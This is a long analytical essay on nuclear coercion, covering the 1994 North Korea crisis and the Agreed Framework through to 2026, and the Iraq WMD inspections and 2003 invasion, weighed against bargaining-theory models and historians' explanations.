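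Officials who knew the secret American war plan expected to win, but in February 1994 they described to reporters an extremely bloody conflict with heavy South Korean losses at the outset, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scenarios for a 2nd Korean War Grim for U.S., South*. The best-known figures come from *The Two Koreas*, a history by the journalist Don Oberdorfer that draws on interviews with officials. The Los Angeles Times' review of the book, also titled *The Two Koreas*, gives an estimate of 1 million people killed, including more than 100,000 American soldiers, and a cost of over $100 billion, about double that of the 1991 Gulf War. Oberdorfer also reports that a May 1994 briefing for Clinton estimated 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties, dead and wounded, in the first 90 days.

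These estimates are for a full-scale war. North Korea might not have responded to the bombing of Yongbyon by starting one, since the war would probably have destroyed its own government, but nobody in Washington could know. If a strike had even a one-in-ten chance of starting a war that killed a million people, the expected toll was 100,000 deaths.

North Korea therefore had a great deal of leverage before it had a usable bomb. Its artillery near Seoul deterred the United States from attacking, but it had been there for decades without bringing North Korea any American oil. Washington paid because the plutonium made it dangerous to do nothing. A North Korea with bombs would be an even greater threat and might sell some of them. If Yongbyon had been in a country without artillery near a major city, the United States might well have bombed it.

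### Jimmy Carter goes to Pyongyang

Former president Carter flew to North Korea in June 1994 as a private citizen, with the administration's uneasy consent. On 16 June, Clinton and his advisers were discussing how many more troops to send to Korea when Carter called to say that Kim Il Sung would freeze the programme and let the inspectors stay if talks resumed. Carter then announced the offer on television, which made it hard for the White House to refuse. Clinton's officials accepted on condition that North Korea not reprocess the spent fuel or refuel the reactor.

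Kim may have found it easier to concede to a private visitor than to a president issuing threats. *Assumption #2* (Borghard, 2021), a study of American coercion, points out that a government that gives in to a threat does so in public and looks weak. Kim could instead present the freeze as a gift to a distinguished guest. But Washington was also considering the sanctions and the reinforcements that week, so the episode doesn't show that courtesy alone would have worked.

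Kim died in July. His son Kim Jong Il took over, and in October the two governments signed a deal.

### What the Agreed Framework promised

The *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), circulated by the IAEA, committed North Korea to freeze its graphite-moderated reactors and "related facilities" within one month, with IAEA inspectors monitoring the freeze. In practice the freeze covered the working reactor, the reprocessing plant, a fuel factory and two much larger reactors under construction. American analysts thought the two larger reactors could have produced enough plutonium for nearly thirty bombs a year.

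In exchange, the United States would organise a consortium to supply two light-water reactors, totalling about 2,000 megawatts, by a target date of 2003. Light-water reactors also make plutonium, but they are a poor choice for a secret bomb programme. Operators have to shut them down to refuel, which is easy to notice, and North Korea would have had to import the enriched fuel. Until the first reactor was running, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, to replace the energy it had given up.

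The two sides also promised to move towards full normalisation of relations. They would lower barriers to trade and investment within three months, open liaison offices and eventually exchange ambassadors. The United States would give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

Gallucci, who signed for the United States, had accepted a long delay in resolving the question that started the crisis, North Korea's past plutonium production. North Korea did not have to satisfy the inspectors about it until a significant portion of the reactor project was complete, just before the key nuclear components arrived, and did not have to finish dismantling its old reactors until the new ones were complete. Neither side had to give up its main bargaining chip at the start, but either could stop halfway.

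The agreement commits the United States only to "make arrangements" for the reactors, although KEDO, the consortium that Washington set up with South Korea and Japan, later summarised this as a promise to "finance and construct" them. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (Clinton 1994), signed the day before the agreement, the president pledged to use "the full powers of my office" to make those arrangements. If the project failed through no fault of North Korea's, he would try to supply the reactors from the United States, subject to the approval of Congress.

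That last condition mattered. Clinton could sign the deal without a Senate vote because it was an executive agreement, but the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* points out that Congress still had a critical role in whether he could carry it out. Republicans won control of both houses less than three weeks after the signing.

### What each side delivered

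| Promise | When it was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at Yongbyon | Within one month | In force from November 1994, with inspectors present, until December 2002 |
| Safe storage of the spent fuel | While the new reactors were being built | Technicians sealed the rods in canisters between 1996 and 2000 |
| Fuel oil | To start within three months and reach 500,000 tons a year | Started in January 1995, often ran late, stopped after November 2002 |
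| Contract for the new reactors | "Best efforts" to sign within six months | Signed after fourteen months |
| Two new reactors | Target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002 and never finished |
| Lower trade barriers | Within three months | A small step in January 1995, a larger one in June 2000 |
| Liaison offices, then ambassadors | No date | Neither side opened an office |
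| Full account of past plutonium | Before key reactor parts arrived | Work never reached that stage |

North Korea kept its main promise: it froze its reactors on time and kept them frozen for eight years. The United States did its part late and incompletely. Congress was slow to fund the oil, and KEDO went into debt to keep deliveries going. The United States spent about $400 million on KEDO in all. The new reactors were priced at more than $4 billion, most of which South Korea and Japan were to pay.

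Some of the delay was North Korea's own fault. In 1996 one of its submarines ran aground on the South Korean coast while trying to pick up a reconnaissance team, and in 1998 North Korea fired a rocket over Japan. Each incident made it harder for the governments funding the reactors to keep paying. American intelligence also wrongly suspected that a huge tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri hid a nuclear site. After the United States offered more food aid, North Korea let in American inspectors, who found empty tunnels in 1999.

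By 2000 relations were improving, and Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state, visited Pyongyang that October. Then George W. Bush took office with advisers who disliked the deal. He named North Korea in his "axis of evil" speech, and according to press reports of a secret review in 2002, the Pentagon listed it among possible targets for nuclear weapons. That listing is hard to reconcile with the promised assurance.

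### The centrifuges and the collapse

In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, went to Pyongyang and accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The Americans left convinced that the North Koreans had admitted it, but North Korea later denied making the admission.

Wit, who coordinated the deal's implementation at the State Department, said the Clinton administration had known about the cheating since 1998, according to the encyclopedia article *Agreed Framework*. The article also cites officials who thought the programme had begun in the mid- or late 1990s.

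North Korea's pursuit of uranium enrichment broke the agreement. The freeze covered reactors and related facilities and did not mention enrichment, but another clause required North Korea to keep taking steps to implement its 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which both had renounced enrichment plants. North Korea was still observing the freeze, the part of the deal that mattered most in the short run.

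KEDO's board voted in November 2002 to stop the oil shipments. Four weeks later North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor. It removed the seals and cameras, sent the inspectors home on 31 December and withdrew from the NPT in January 2003. It then reprocessed the 8,000 rods. Washington had stopped paying for the oil because of a uranium programme that was probably years away from producing a bomb, and within months North Korea's plutonium programme was ready to produce several.

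John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later wrote in his memoir that the intelligence on enrichment was "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework".

### Why pay in instalments?

If one side buys peace from another with a single large payment, the recipient has the same reason to make threats the next day as it had before. Schwarz and Sonin's economics paper *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (2004, published in a journal in 2008) shows why the threatened side does better to pay a little at a time.

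In the model, a potential aggressor can start a war and the victim can change the rate of payment at any moment. Neither can make a binding promise, but their bargain holds without a court or a treaty because each has something to lose later by breaking it. For example, if war would be worth 5 a year to the aggressor and the victim pays 5 a year, the aggressor has no reason to attack while the payments continue. The victim keeps paying because stopping would bring a war that costs it more.

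Payments can also strengthen the aggressor, which will then want more. If both sides care only about average gains and losses, the bargain can still hold, with payments that rise and then level off. In one of the paper's examples, an aggressor that had received no payments would gain 1 a year from war, and the payments needed to keep the peace rise towards about 1.6. If both sides dislike risk, there may be no workable series of payments, because the victim would rather fight now than face ever larger demands.

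All this assumes that the aggressor would gain from war, but North Korea would have lost a war disastrously. Schwarz and Sonin find that a blackmailer in that position gets nothing if its only threat is all-out war, since everyone knows it won't carry the threat out. It needs brinkmanship, which means taking a step that might lead to war but won't necessarily do so. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that war would leave North Korea worse off by 100 a year and that a provocation carries a 2 percent risk of war. If a provocation can restore payments of 3 a year, while letting a missed payment pass would mean getting nothing ever again, the risk is worth taking, because the expected gain is 2.94 (98 percent of 3) and the expected loss is 2 (2 percent of 100).

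The paper's example is an eighteenth-century French diplomat, the Chevalier d'Eon, who held papers about his king's secret plans to invade Britain. Publishing them all would have ruined d'Eon, so he published a small part of them in a pamphlet, and the king granted him an allowance. Yongbyon likewise let North Korea carry out its threat in many small steps. It could give notice of leaving a treaty, unload fuel or take down a camera, and each step frightened Washington without starting a war.

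Schwarz and Sonin never mention North Korea, but the oil deliveries are a fair test of their idea. KEDO delivered oil in regular shipments that it could stop, in return for a continuing freeze that North Korea could also stop. This eased the problem from the bargaining model, in which a state that has sold its weapon can no longer enforce the price. The freeze survived late shipments, which fits their idea if North Korea still expected more oil, and it ended soon after the shipments did.

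The model fits this case imperfectly. It assumes that each side sees everything the other does, so it cannot account for a centrifuge programme hidden behind a genuine reactor freeze. Oil was also a small part of what North Korea hoped to receive, compared with the new reactors and normal relations. By 2002 the new reactors were years behind schedule and Bush had named the country as part of an "axis of evil". North Korea may have broken out because it no longer believed in the rest of the bargain, in which case the oil cut-off was mainly a trigger.

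### The later rounds

From 2003 the United States negotiated with North Korea alongside China, Japan, Russia and South Korea in the Six-Party Talks. In September 2005 North Korea agreed in principle to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes. Days earlier, the U.S. Treasury had accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million of North Korean funds, and other banks grew wary of North Korean customers. North Korea boycotted the talks and in October 2006 tested its first nuclear device.

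Negotiators then went back to exchanging aid for nuclear limits in stages. In 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down Yongbyon for 50,000 tons of oil and to disable it for aid equivalent to another 950,000 tons of oil. It got the Macau money back, closed the reactor, and in 2008 blew up the cooling tower. The deal broke down over how inspectors would check North Korea's declaration of its nuclear activities, and the country tested a second nuclear device in 2009. In 2010 it showed visiting American scholars a hall of centrifuges at Yongbyon.

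The "Leap Day" deal of 29 February 2012 lasted about six weeks. North Korea, now led by Kim Jong Un, agreed to stop nuclear and long-range missile tests and to halt enrichment at Yongbyon, and the United States offered 240,000 tons of food aid. In April North Korea launched a satellite. Washington said this broke the ban on missile tests, but Pyongyang said satellites didn't count, and the written statements had not settled whether the ban covered them. North Korea carried out four more nuclear tests between 2013 and 2017.

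Donald Trump and Kim met in Singapore in June 2018, in Hanoi in February 2019 and briefly on the border between the Koreas in June 2019. In Hanoi, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon in exchange for relief from the heaviest sanctions. Trump wanted more than Yongbyon, and they parted without a deal. CBS News' *Trump says he expects to meet again with North Korea's Kim* (2026) describes Trump as having nothing to show for the three meetings.

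### Extortion, or a bargain that Washington underpaid?

Critics thought in 1994 that Clinton had given in to blackmail. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, remarked that "it is always possible to get an agreement when you give enough away". On this reading, North Korea created a danger, took payment for pausing it, secretly started another, and later sought payment for Yongbyon a second time. Much of what happened after 2002 supports this view.

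Leon Sigal, a former *New York Times* editorial writer, explains the same events by reciprocity. In *Disarming Strangers* (1998) he argues that North Korea cooperated when Washington did and retaliated when it didn't, and that threats achieved little until the Americans tried a real exchange. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was one of the scholars who saw the centrifuges in 2010. His *Hinge Points* (2023) describes moments when American leaders walked away from an imperfect deal without weighing what North Korea could then build. His clearest case is the decision to abandon the Framework in 2002. He thinks Washington made similar mistakes after the 2012 satellite launch and at the Hanoi summit.

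Whether this was extortion depends on what North Korea would have done without an offer. An extortionist threatens to do something he has no other reason to do. But Kim Il Sung was interested in the bomb decades before anyone offered to pay him, and his enemies gave him an obvious reason to want one. To that extent, the United States was paying North Korea to give up something it valued. The timing of North Korea's provocations looks more like extortion, especially unloading the fuel during a dispute about what the fuel could reveal.

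The secret centrifuges are the biggest difficulty for Sigal's reading. North Korea may have started them as insurance when oil deliveries ran late and the sanctions stayed in place. But if the work began in the mid-1990s, North Korea had hardly had time to be disappointed by the Americans. Pinkston (2003), in *Bargaining Failure and the North Korean Nuclear Program's Impact*, notes that some analysts believe North Korea had wanted nuclear weapons for a long time. If they are right, prompt deliveries would not have ended the programme.

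Even so, the deal looks like good value. For about $400 million, less than half a percent of the estimated cost of a war, the United States stopped plutonium production for eight years. The two large unfinished reactors decayed during the freeze, and North Korea never completed them. If it had finished them on schedule, it could have had material for well over a hundred bombs by the time of Kelly's visit or soon after. The critics are probably right that payment could not have made North Korea give up its ambition, but that is a weak reason to have stopped paying for the freeze. Their more serious worry is that other governments would learn to make the same demand. Whether that worry was justified depends on what those governments did.

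Sigal and Hecker make a stronger case about 2002 than about North Korea's intentions. Washington could have confronted North Korea over the centrifuges while keeping the plutonium frozen. Bush's officials rightly objected to the cheating and feared that continued payment would reward it, but ending the payments gave North Korea a plutonium route to a bomb as well as a uranium one.

### The arsenal in 2026

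Outsiders can only estimate how many nuclear weapons North Korea has. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) suggests that it may have assembled around 60 warheads and has enough fissile material for at least 30 more. Han's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) gives a range of 60 to 100 weapons and the capacity to make material for another 7 to 18 each year. Trump said in August that there were 57. The next day, South Korea's defence minister told parliament that the usual estimate was 80 to 120, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). Some of the difference may come from counting finished warheads in one case and potential ones in another.

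North Korea has also ruled out, at least in public, giving up its nuclear programme, which was the subject of the earlier talks. It has written its status as a "responsible nuclear weapons state" into its constitution, which Han interprets as a long-term commitment to keep and modernise the arsenal. Hürriyet Daily News' *Kim's sister says only 'idiots' think N Korea to give up nukes* (2026) reports that Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, said in September that this status was "absolute" and called people who still hoped for disarmament "idiots". In 2011, North Korean officials had already cited Libya as a warning against disarming.

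Washington reportedly now demands less of North Korea. Super Express' *Trump wyciągnął rękę do Kim Dzong Una. Nie osiągnięto porozumienia* (2026), a Polish newspaper report relaying the *Wall Street Journal*'s findings, says that for a new summit American officials considered offering a formal end to the Korean War and a statement that would neither recognise North Korea as a nuclear state nor require it to dismantle everything. In return they wanted limits on nuclear and missile tests. They also considered opening liaison offices, which the two governments had first promised each other in 1994.

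Trump visited China in November 2026 and left without seeing Kim, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump* (2026). Days later Kim toured two factories that produce nuclear material and called for more weapons. He described the arsenal's growth as "an irreversible reality", according to Texas Public Radio's *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). The head of the IAEA had just warned that North Korea was expanding its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Kim has said he could return to talks if the United States drops its "hostile policy" and respects North Korea's position as a nuclear state. Analysts think he wants that recognition so that he can demand an end to sanctions while keeping his nuclear weapons.

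## Why did Washington invade Iraq over weapons it no longer had?

Iraq had no deterrent comparable to the North Korean artillery near Seoul. American troops had driven its army out of Kuwait in 1991 with few losses, and officials in Washington expected another war to be easy, but they were not sure whether Iraq still had WMD. The United States invaded in March 2003, giving as its main public reason weapons that Iraq had secretly destroyed about twelve years earlier.

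American officials had grounds to distrust Iraq. Israeli aircraft bombed its Osirak reactor in June 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded by spending more on his nuclear programme and hiding it better. Pauly's chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, in *The Art of Coercion* (2025), draws partly on Saddam's recordings of meetings with his advisers, which American forces captured after the invasion. According to the chapter, Iraqi scientists avoided sensitive foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies, and by 1986 they had separated uranium isotopes. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, they began a crash effort to build a bomb in six months. Two scholars whom Pauly cites think that Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons in the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. The IAEA, which its later director Mohamed ElBaradei compared to "a beat cop with a blindfold", had missed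 all this while inspecting the sites that Iraq declared.

### The secret destruction of 1991

The UN Security Council set the terms of the cease-fire in Resolution 687, on 3 April 1991. Iraq had to give up all nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would check the chemical, biological and missile work, and the IAEA the nuclear work. A breach of the terms would void the cease-fire, and the Council would keep the sanctions it had imposed over Kuwait until it agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq had been importing 70 percent of its food, medicine and farm chemicals, so the sanctions hurt ordinary Iraqis badly.

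Saddam at first told his scientists to restart their centrifuge work. He soon changed his mind because he wanted to avoid another attack, and ordered his officials to destroy the forbidden weapons and the evidence that they had existed. His son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who oversaw the weapons programmes, persuaded him to declare only what the inspectors already knew. Saddam and his advisers expected a short inspection that would find nothing and end the sanctions.

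Iraqi officials made a disastrous mistake by destroying the weapons without witnesses and getting rid of many of the records, because they could not prove later that they had disarmed. Inspectors kept finding things that Iraq had not declared, and the Iraqis usually confessed only when shown evidence, a pattern American officials called "cheat and retreat". In September 1991 Iraqi guards trapped inspectors in a car park to stop them leaving with nuclear documents. At Rashdiya, the site of Iraq's centrifuge laboratory, workers tore the building down to the studs, removed the topsoil and put up an exact replica with no detectable trace of enriched uranium. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge research, first assumed that the cover-ups were meant to save the programme for later, but by 1993 he had decided that they were mostly a reaction to foreign pressure.

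In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, after refusing it for two years, and hoped that the Security Council would lift the sanctions immediately. France and Russia wanted to lift them gradually to reward partial compliance, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to pressure the Council into lifting the sanctions, but the Council stayed united and he backed down.

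### The defector and the chicken farm

On 7 August 1995 Kamel fled to Jordan, where he told UN inspectors and American intelligence about biological warheads, the crash programme to build a bomb and a network of illicit suppliers in Europe. Within a week Saddam's officials had drawn up a list of everything Kamel knew, noting what Iraq had not yet declared. They packed documents, microfiches and computer disks into boxes, drove them to Kamel's chicken farm and locked them in a henhouse. Then one of the officials hinted to the inspectors that they should look there.

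A CIA review in 2004 concluded that this odd performance had been a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment ended in 1995. At the time, Western analysts assumed that Iraq must be hiding more, because it had already hidden so much so well. Dick Cheney, Bush's vice president, later cited the affair as proof that Washington often learned more from defectors than from inspectors. He did not mention that Kamel had also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

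UNSCOM now began investigating Iraq's methods of concealment, which took its inspectors to military bases and Saddam's palaces. The Iraqis suspected that the real aim was to overthrow him, and American officials gave them reasons to think so. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in March 1997 that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its WMD obligations. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made removing Saddam American policy. He told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

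Iraq stopped cooperating with UN weapons inspectors in August 1998. The inspectors left on 16 December, and American and British forces bombed suspected weapons sites over the next few days. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years.

### The inspectors return

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Bush and his advisers became much less willing to tolerate doubt about Iraq's weapons. Under the threat of invasion, Saddam agreed in September 2002 to readmit inspectors, and the Security Council set tougher terms for inspections in November. Hans Blix, who led the new inspection body, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and people to interview. The most tangible violation his teams found was two types of missile that could fly about thirty kilometres beyond the permitted range. ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March 2003 that the IAEA had found no evidence of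 a revived nuclear programme. Ten days later Bush gave Saddam forty-eight hours to leave the country, and the invasion began on 20 March.

The Iraq Survey Group, a large team of American, British and Australian specialists, then searched the country. Its main report, published in 2004, is known as the Duelfer Report after the group's head, Charles Duelfer. He concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The group found only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. Iraq appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and it gave up hope of quickly making more when inspectors demolished its main plant in 1996.

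Duelfer also thought Saddam meant to rebuild his weapons programs once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran, although the searchers found no written plan. So inspections and sanctions had worked much better than almost anyone in Washington believed, but it was reasonable to worry about what would happen when they ended.

### Why Iraq did not clear itself

One explanation is that Saddam wanted others to be unsure whether he had weapons. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may or may not have WMD and can preserve that uncertainty by refusing inspections. Suppose (the figures are invented) that Iran would gain 10 by attacking an unarmed Iraq and lose 60 by attacking an armed one. Iran would then gain on average from attacking only if it thought the chance that Iraq was armed was below one in seven. If Saddam could keep that estimate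 at 30 percent, he would deter Iran even without WMD.

Baliga and Sjöström find that doubt about whether a state has weapons can reduce their spread, since a state that benefits from the doubt has less reason to build them. But the bluff does not always protect the state from attack, and by hiding the truth it can lead the big power into an expensive mistake. A 30 percent chance that Iraq has weapons may be enough to frighten Iran, but it may also be enough to make the United States invade.

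The Iraq Survey Group favoured the explanation that Saddam let others suspect he had weapons in order to deter Iran. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how Washington would react. Pauly finds no new evidence for this explanation in the captured records. It also fits awkwardly with the Iraqi government's flat public denials that it had any weapons, the most elaborate of which was a declaration of about 12,000 pages in December 2002. Shortly before Iraq's break with UN inspectors in 1998, Saddam told his colleagues in private, "We have nothing; not even one screw," because he was afraid that even they might think otherwise.

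According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020), every honest admission by Iraq proved that an earlier declaration had been false, which made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions. Continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. In a talk on the same research, Braut-Hegghammer adds that by 2002 any new confession of past deception would have strengthened the case for war.

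The recordings show Saddam's advisers struggling with this in May 1995. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit that Iraq had once had a biological weapons programme, because the gap in its story was too large for the French and Russians to defend. Kamel was wary of admitting that Iraq had loaded the agents into warheads, so he looked for a way to account for seventeen tons of destroyed agent without revealing this. In July Iraq admitted to the programme but denied filling any warheads. Kamel defected in August and told the inspectors about the warheads.

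Braut-Hegghammer also argues that Saddam could not fully control his officials. They feared that a disclosure might enrage him even if he had authorised it, so they did not always obey orders to cooperate with inspectors. They also told him what he wanted to hear. In 1985 a senior official promised him that the nuclear programme would succeed by 1990, apparently without consulting the programme's other leaders. When a frightened official withheld a file, inspectors could not easily tell whether the regime was hiding a weapon.

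Pauly thinks this account puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. In his reading, Saddam and his advisers gradually came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. In August 1991 Saddam complained that he had given the Americans everything and received "not even a piece of bread". Aziz predicted in 1995 that once the technical excuses ran out, Washington would keep the sanctions for political reasons. He seems to have been right. Lee Feinstein, a State Department official at the time, recalled that Congress "would have leapt down our throats" if the administration had drastically loosened the sanctions. Rolf Ekéus, who ran UNSCOM, later said that lifting them was politically untenable for American leaders. Pauly calls the general problem the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more believable also make it harder to believe the promise not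 to punish if the target complies.

The timing of Iraq's disclosures supports Pauly's argument. Iraq confessed freely when it thought its opponents already knew, as it did after Kamel's defection, and it gave up on cooperation after years without reward. Pauly concedes that the return of the inspectors in 2002 fits less well, since Iraq let them in when it trusted American promises least. But an American army was preparing to invade, and Iraq had no programme left to protect.

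Braut-Hegghammer explains why confessing would have hurt Iraq, and Pauly explains why Iraq expected nothing in return, so their accounts are mostly compatible. Both seem better supported than the theory of deliberate ambiguity because they rest largely on what Iraqi leaders said to one another at the time. Saddam may have misled his advisers, but he had less reason to mislead them than to mislead an American interrogator.

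### Going to war on a 30 percent chance

Washington's decision can look rational even though it was wrong about the weapons. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models a weak state that chooses whether to build a weapon and a strong state that can attack before the weapon is ready. If the strong state could see everything, its threat to attack as soon as work began would deter the weak state from starting, and there would be no war. If the strong state cannot see everything, the weak state may be tempted to build in secret and present the finished weapon as a fait accompli. The strong state knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence.

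Suppose that an armed Iraq would do the United States 60 units of harm, that a war to prevent this would be expected to do 15, and that the chance of a real weapons programme is 30 percent. War then looks rational because it prevents 18 units of harm on average (0.3 × 60), even though there is a 70 percent chance that the invaders will find nothing. With these numbers, war looks worthwhile whenever the chance of a programme is above 25 percent (15 ÷ 60).

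In *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), a summary of their argument, Debs and Monteiro use the model to explain the timing of the war. After September 2001, Bush's advisers worried, on flimsy intelligence, that Iraq might give terrorists a nuclear weapon, so they expected more harm from an armed Iraq. They also had less trust that the intelligence agencies would warn them in time. Cheney's reported "one percent doctrine" was that the United States had to treat even very unlikely catastrophes as if they were certain. In the example, a 1 percent chance of a programme would justify the war only if the harm from an armed Iraq were at least 1,500.

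The model also explains why Bush attacked Iraq and not North Korea, which really was building a bomb. A war with North Korea would have been far more destructive, and North Korean artillery already limited what the United States could do, so a bomb would make less difference. If the harm from a war were 100 and the harm from a North Korean bomb were 40, attacking would be a mistake even if Washington were certain that the weapons programme existed.

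The case for war depends heavily on what Washington could have learned by waiting. Suppose inspectors have an even chance of finding a real programme within a few months, and they find nothing. The chance that the programme exists falls from 30 percent to about 18 percent. Prevention is now worth less than 11, so a war costing 15 no longer makes sense. But if officials think inspectors would find only one real programme in ten, an empty search lowers the chance only to about 28 percent. Prevention is then still worth almost 17, and war still looks worthwhile. So if others in the White House shared Cheney's low opinion of inspectors, Blix and ElBaradei could have searched for months without changing many minds.

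David Lake, a political scientist (not the Anthony Lake who wrote about backlash states), doubts that such models are enough. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010/11), he accepts that problems of information and commitment were central to the war. But according to Debs and Monteiro, he objects that these problems exist everywhere, so they cannot explain why the United States invaded Iraq. Lake also blames bias and self-delusion. In his view, American officials did not get the best information about what the war would cost and ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes.

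Debs and Monteiro answer that the problems are worse in some places than in others, which is a fair reply about North Korea. It does less to answer Lake's other complaint, because the model shows that a government with certain beliefs would attack, but not whether those beliefs were sensible. Debs and Monteiro admit that the model cannot explain why Bush's officials thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much.

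Debs and Monteiro also disagree with Pauly about whose promise was the problem. They argue that Saddam could not credibly promise to stay disarmed, while Pauly stresses that the United States could not credibly promise to leave him alone if he did. Both promises were hard to believe. Duelfer's finding that Saddam hoped to rearm supports Debs and Monteiro, and Albright's speech supports Pauly.

### The price of keeping Saddam contained

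In *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, Coe (2012) argues, much as Powell does, that keeping the peace can cost more than fighting, and he applies this argument to Iraq. He attributes the war to the costs of arming, and by "arming" he means expensive efforts to shift the balance of power. Coe had worked in the American defence community, and he found that no academic explanation of the war matched what he had heard policy advisers in Washington discuss before the invasion.

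After 1991 the United States kept forces in the Gulf, patrolled the skies over northern and southern Iraq and enforced the sanctions. Suppose these measures keep the chance of an Iraqi weapon down to 10 percent. If the harm from a weapon is 60, as before, the expected harm is only 6, far less than the 15 from a war. But if containment also imposes a burden of 1 a year for twenty years, the total without war rises to 26. War then looks less harmful, even though Washington believes, correctly, that Iraq is probably unarmed.

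Containment was also becoming less effective. Alterman's *Coercive Diplomacy against Iraq, 1990–98* describes sanctions that were "visibly fraying" by the early 2000s, as other governments lost interest and Iraqi officials got better at evading the restrictions.

Three economists at the University of Chicago, Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel, tried to make this comparison in dollars, using what people believed before the invasion. In a 2006 paper, they estimated that containment would cost nearly $300 billion in the long run, or as much as $700 billion if they allowed for several security risks, and that war would cost $100 billion to $870 billion. On these figures, war could look cheaper than containment, but only to someone fairly optimistic about the war. The comparison also assumes that war would end the expense, but American troops stayed in Iraq until the end of 2011 and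 returned in 2014 to fight the Islamic State.

### What the war cost

Officials who made predictions in public were mostly very optimistic.

| | Before the invasion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American spending | $50–60 billion, according to the White House budget director; $100–200 billion, according to Bush's chief economic adviser | About $815 billion in war funding by 2014 |
| Length of the war | Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, doubted that it would last six months | Almost nine years until the troops left |
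| American military deaths | The closest precedent was 148 combat deaths in 1991 | About 4,500 by the end of 2011 |
| Iraqi civilian deaths | No official public forecast | More than 100,000 documented violent deaths by the end of 2011 |

The $815 billion is a Congressional Research Service estimate of what Congress provided, and it leaves out much of the later cost. Researchers at Brown University put the total for Iraq and Syria at about $2.9 trillion, including interest and the care of veterans up to 2050. The count of Iraqi deaths is also a minimum, because it relies mainly on reported deaths. A household survey published in 2013 produced an estimate of roughly half a million deaths above the normal number between 2003 and 2011, from violence and from causes such as the collapse of medical care, but the margin of error was very wide.

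These costs, most of which came after the invaders had won, would have changed the answer in the preventive-war example. If the 15 stands for $200 billion, the highest of the official figures, then $815 billion corresponds to about 61. An armed Iraq was assumed to cost 60, so the war would have cost more than it prevented even if the programme had certainly existed, and even without counting Iraqi deaths. The scale is invented, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that misjudging the occupation was at least as serious an error as misjudging the weapons.

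### Did Washington want Saddam gone anyway?

Historians still disagree about why Bush went to war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) sorts them into two schools. The "security school" holds that Bush wanted to protect Americans from the combination of Iraqi WMD and terrorism. The "hegemony school" holds that he wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, partly by spreading liberal government. Stieb's earlier *The Regime Change Consensus* (2019) places the decision within more than a decade of American argument about containing Iraq, which helps explain why so many politicians outside the Bush administration also wanted Saddam gone.

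Plenty of evidence indicates that Bush decided early to remove Saddam. In April 2002 he told an interviewer, "I have made up my mind that Saddam needs to go." That July Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, told the diplomat Richard Haass to save his breath because the president had already decided about Iraq. In March 2003, after demanding that Saddam leave the country, Bush said privately that American troops would go in even if Saddam left.

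These remarks do not settle the matter between the two schools, because a president who believed that Saddam would always go back to building weapons might want him gone for that reason. The security school has more trouble explaining Washington's lack of interest in the inspections. If the weapons were the main concern, months of searching that found almost nothing should have made Bush at least hesitate. The generals had given him a reason to hurry, since they could not keep tens of thousands of troops ready in Kuwait through the summer heat, but that problem arose from the decision to send the troops.

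Butt (2019) argues in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* that the war was "performative". In his account, a dominant state wants everyone to be afraid to challenge it, and after the attacks of September 2001 American leaders wanted to demonstrate their strength. If this is right, no Iraqi concession could have prevented the war, because only a victory would have demonstrated that strength. The theory explains well why American leaders lost interest in a peaceful outcome. It is harder to test than the others, since officials rarely admit that they are fighting to make an impression, and a demonstration could have had several targets.

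Haun (2010), in *On Death Ground*, points out that great powers sometimes make demands they expect the other side to refuse, because a refusal helps justify the war they already prefer. Bush tried this with Iraq, but Saddam accepted the Security Council's terms. That deprived Bush of his justification, and he invaded anyway in 2003. In February of that year, an Iraqi official had told Blix that the war would happen whatever either of them did.

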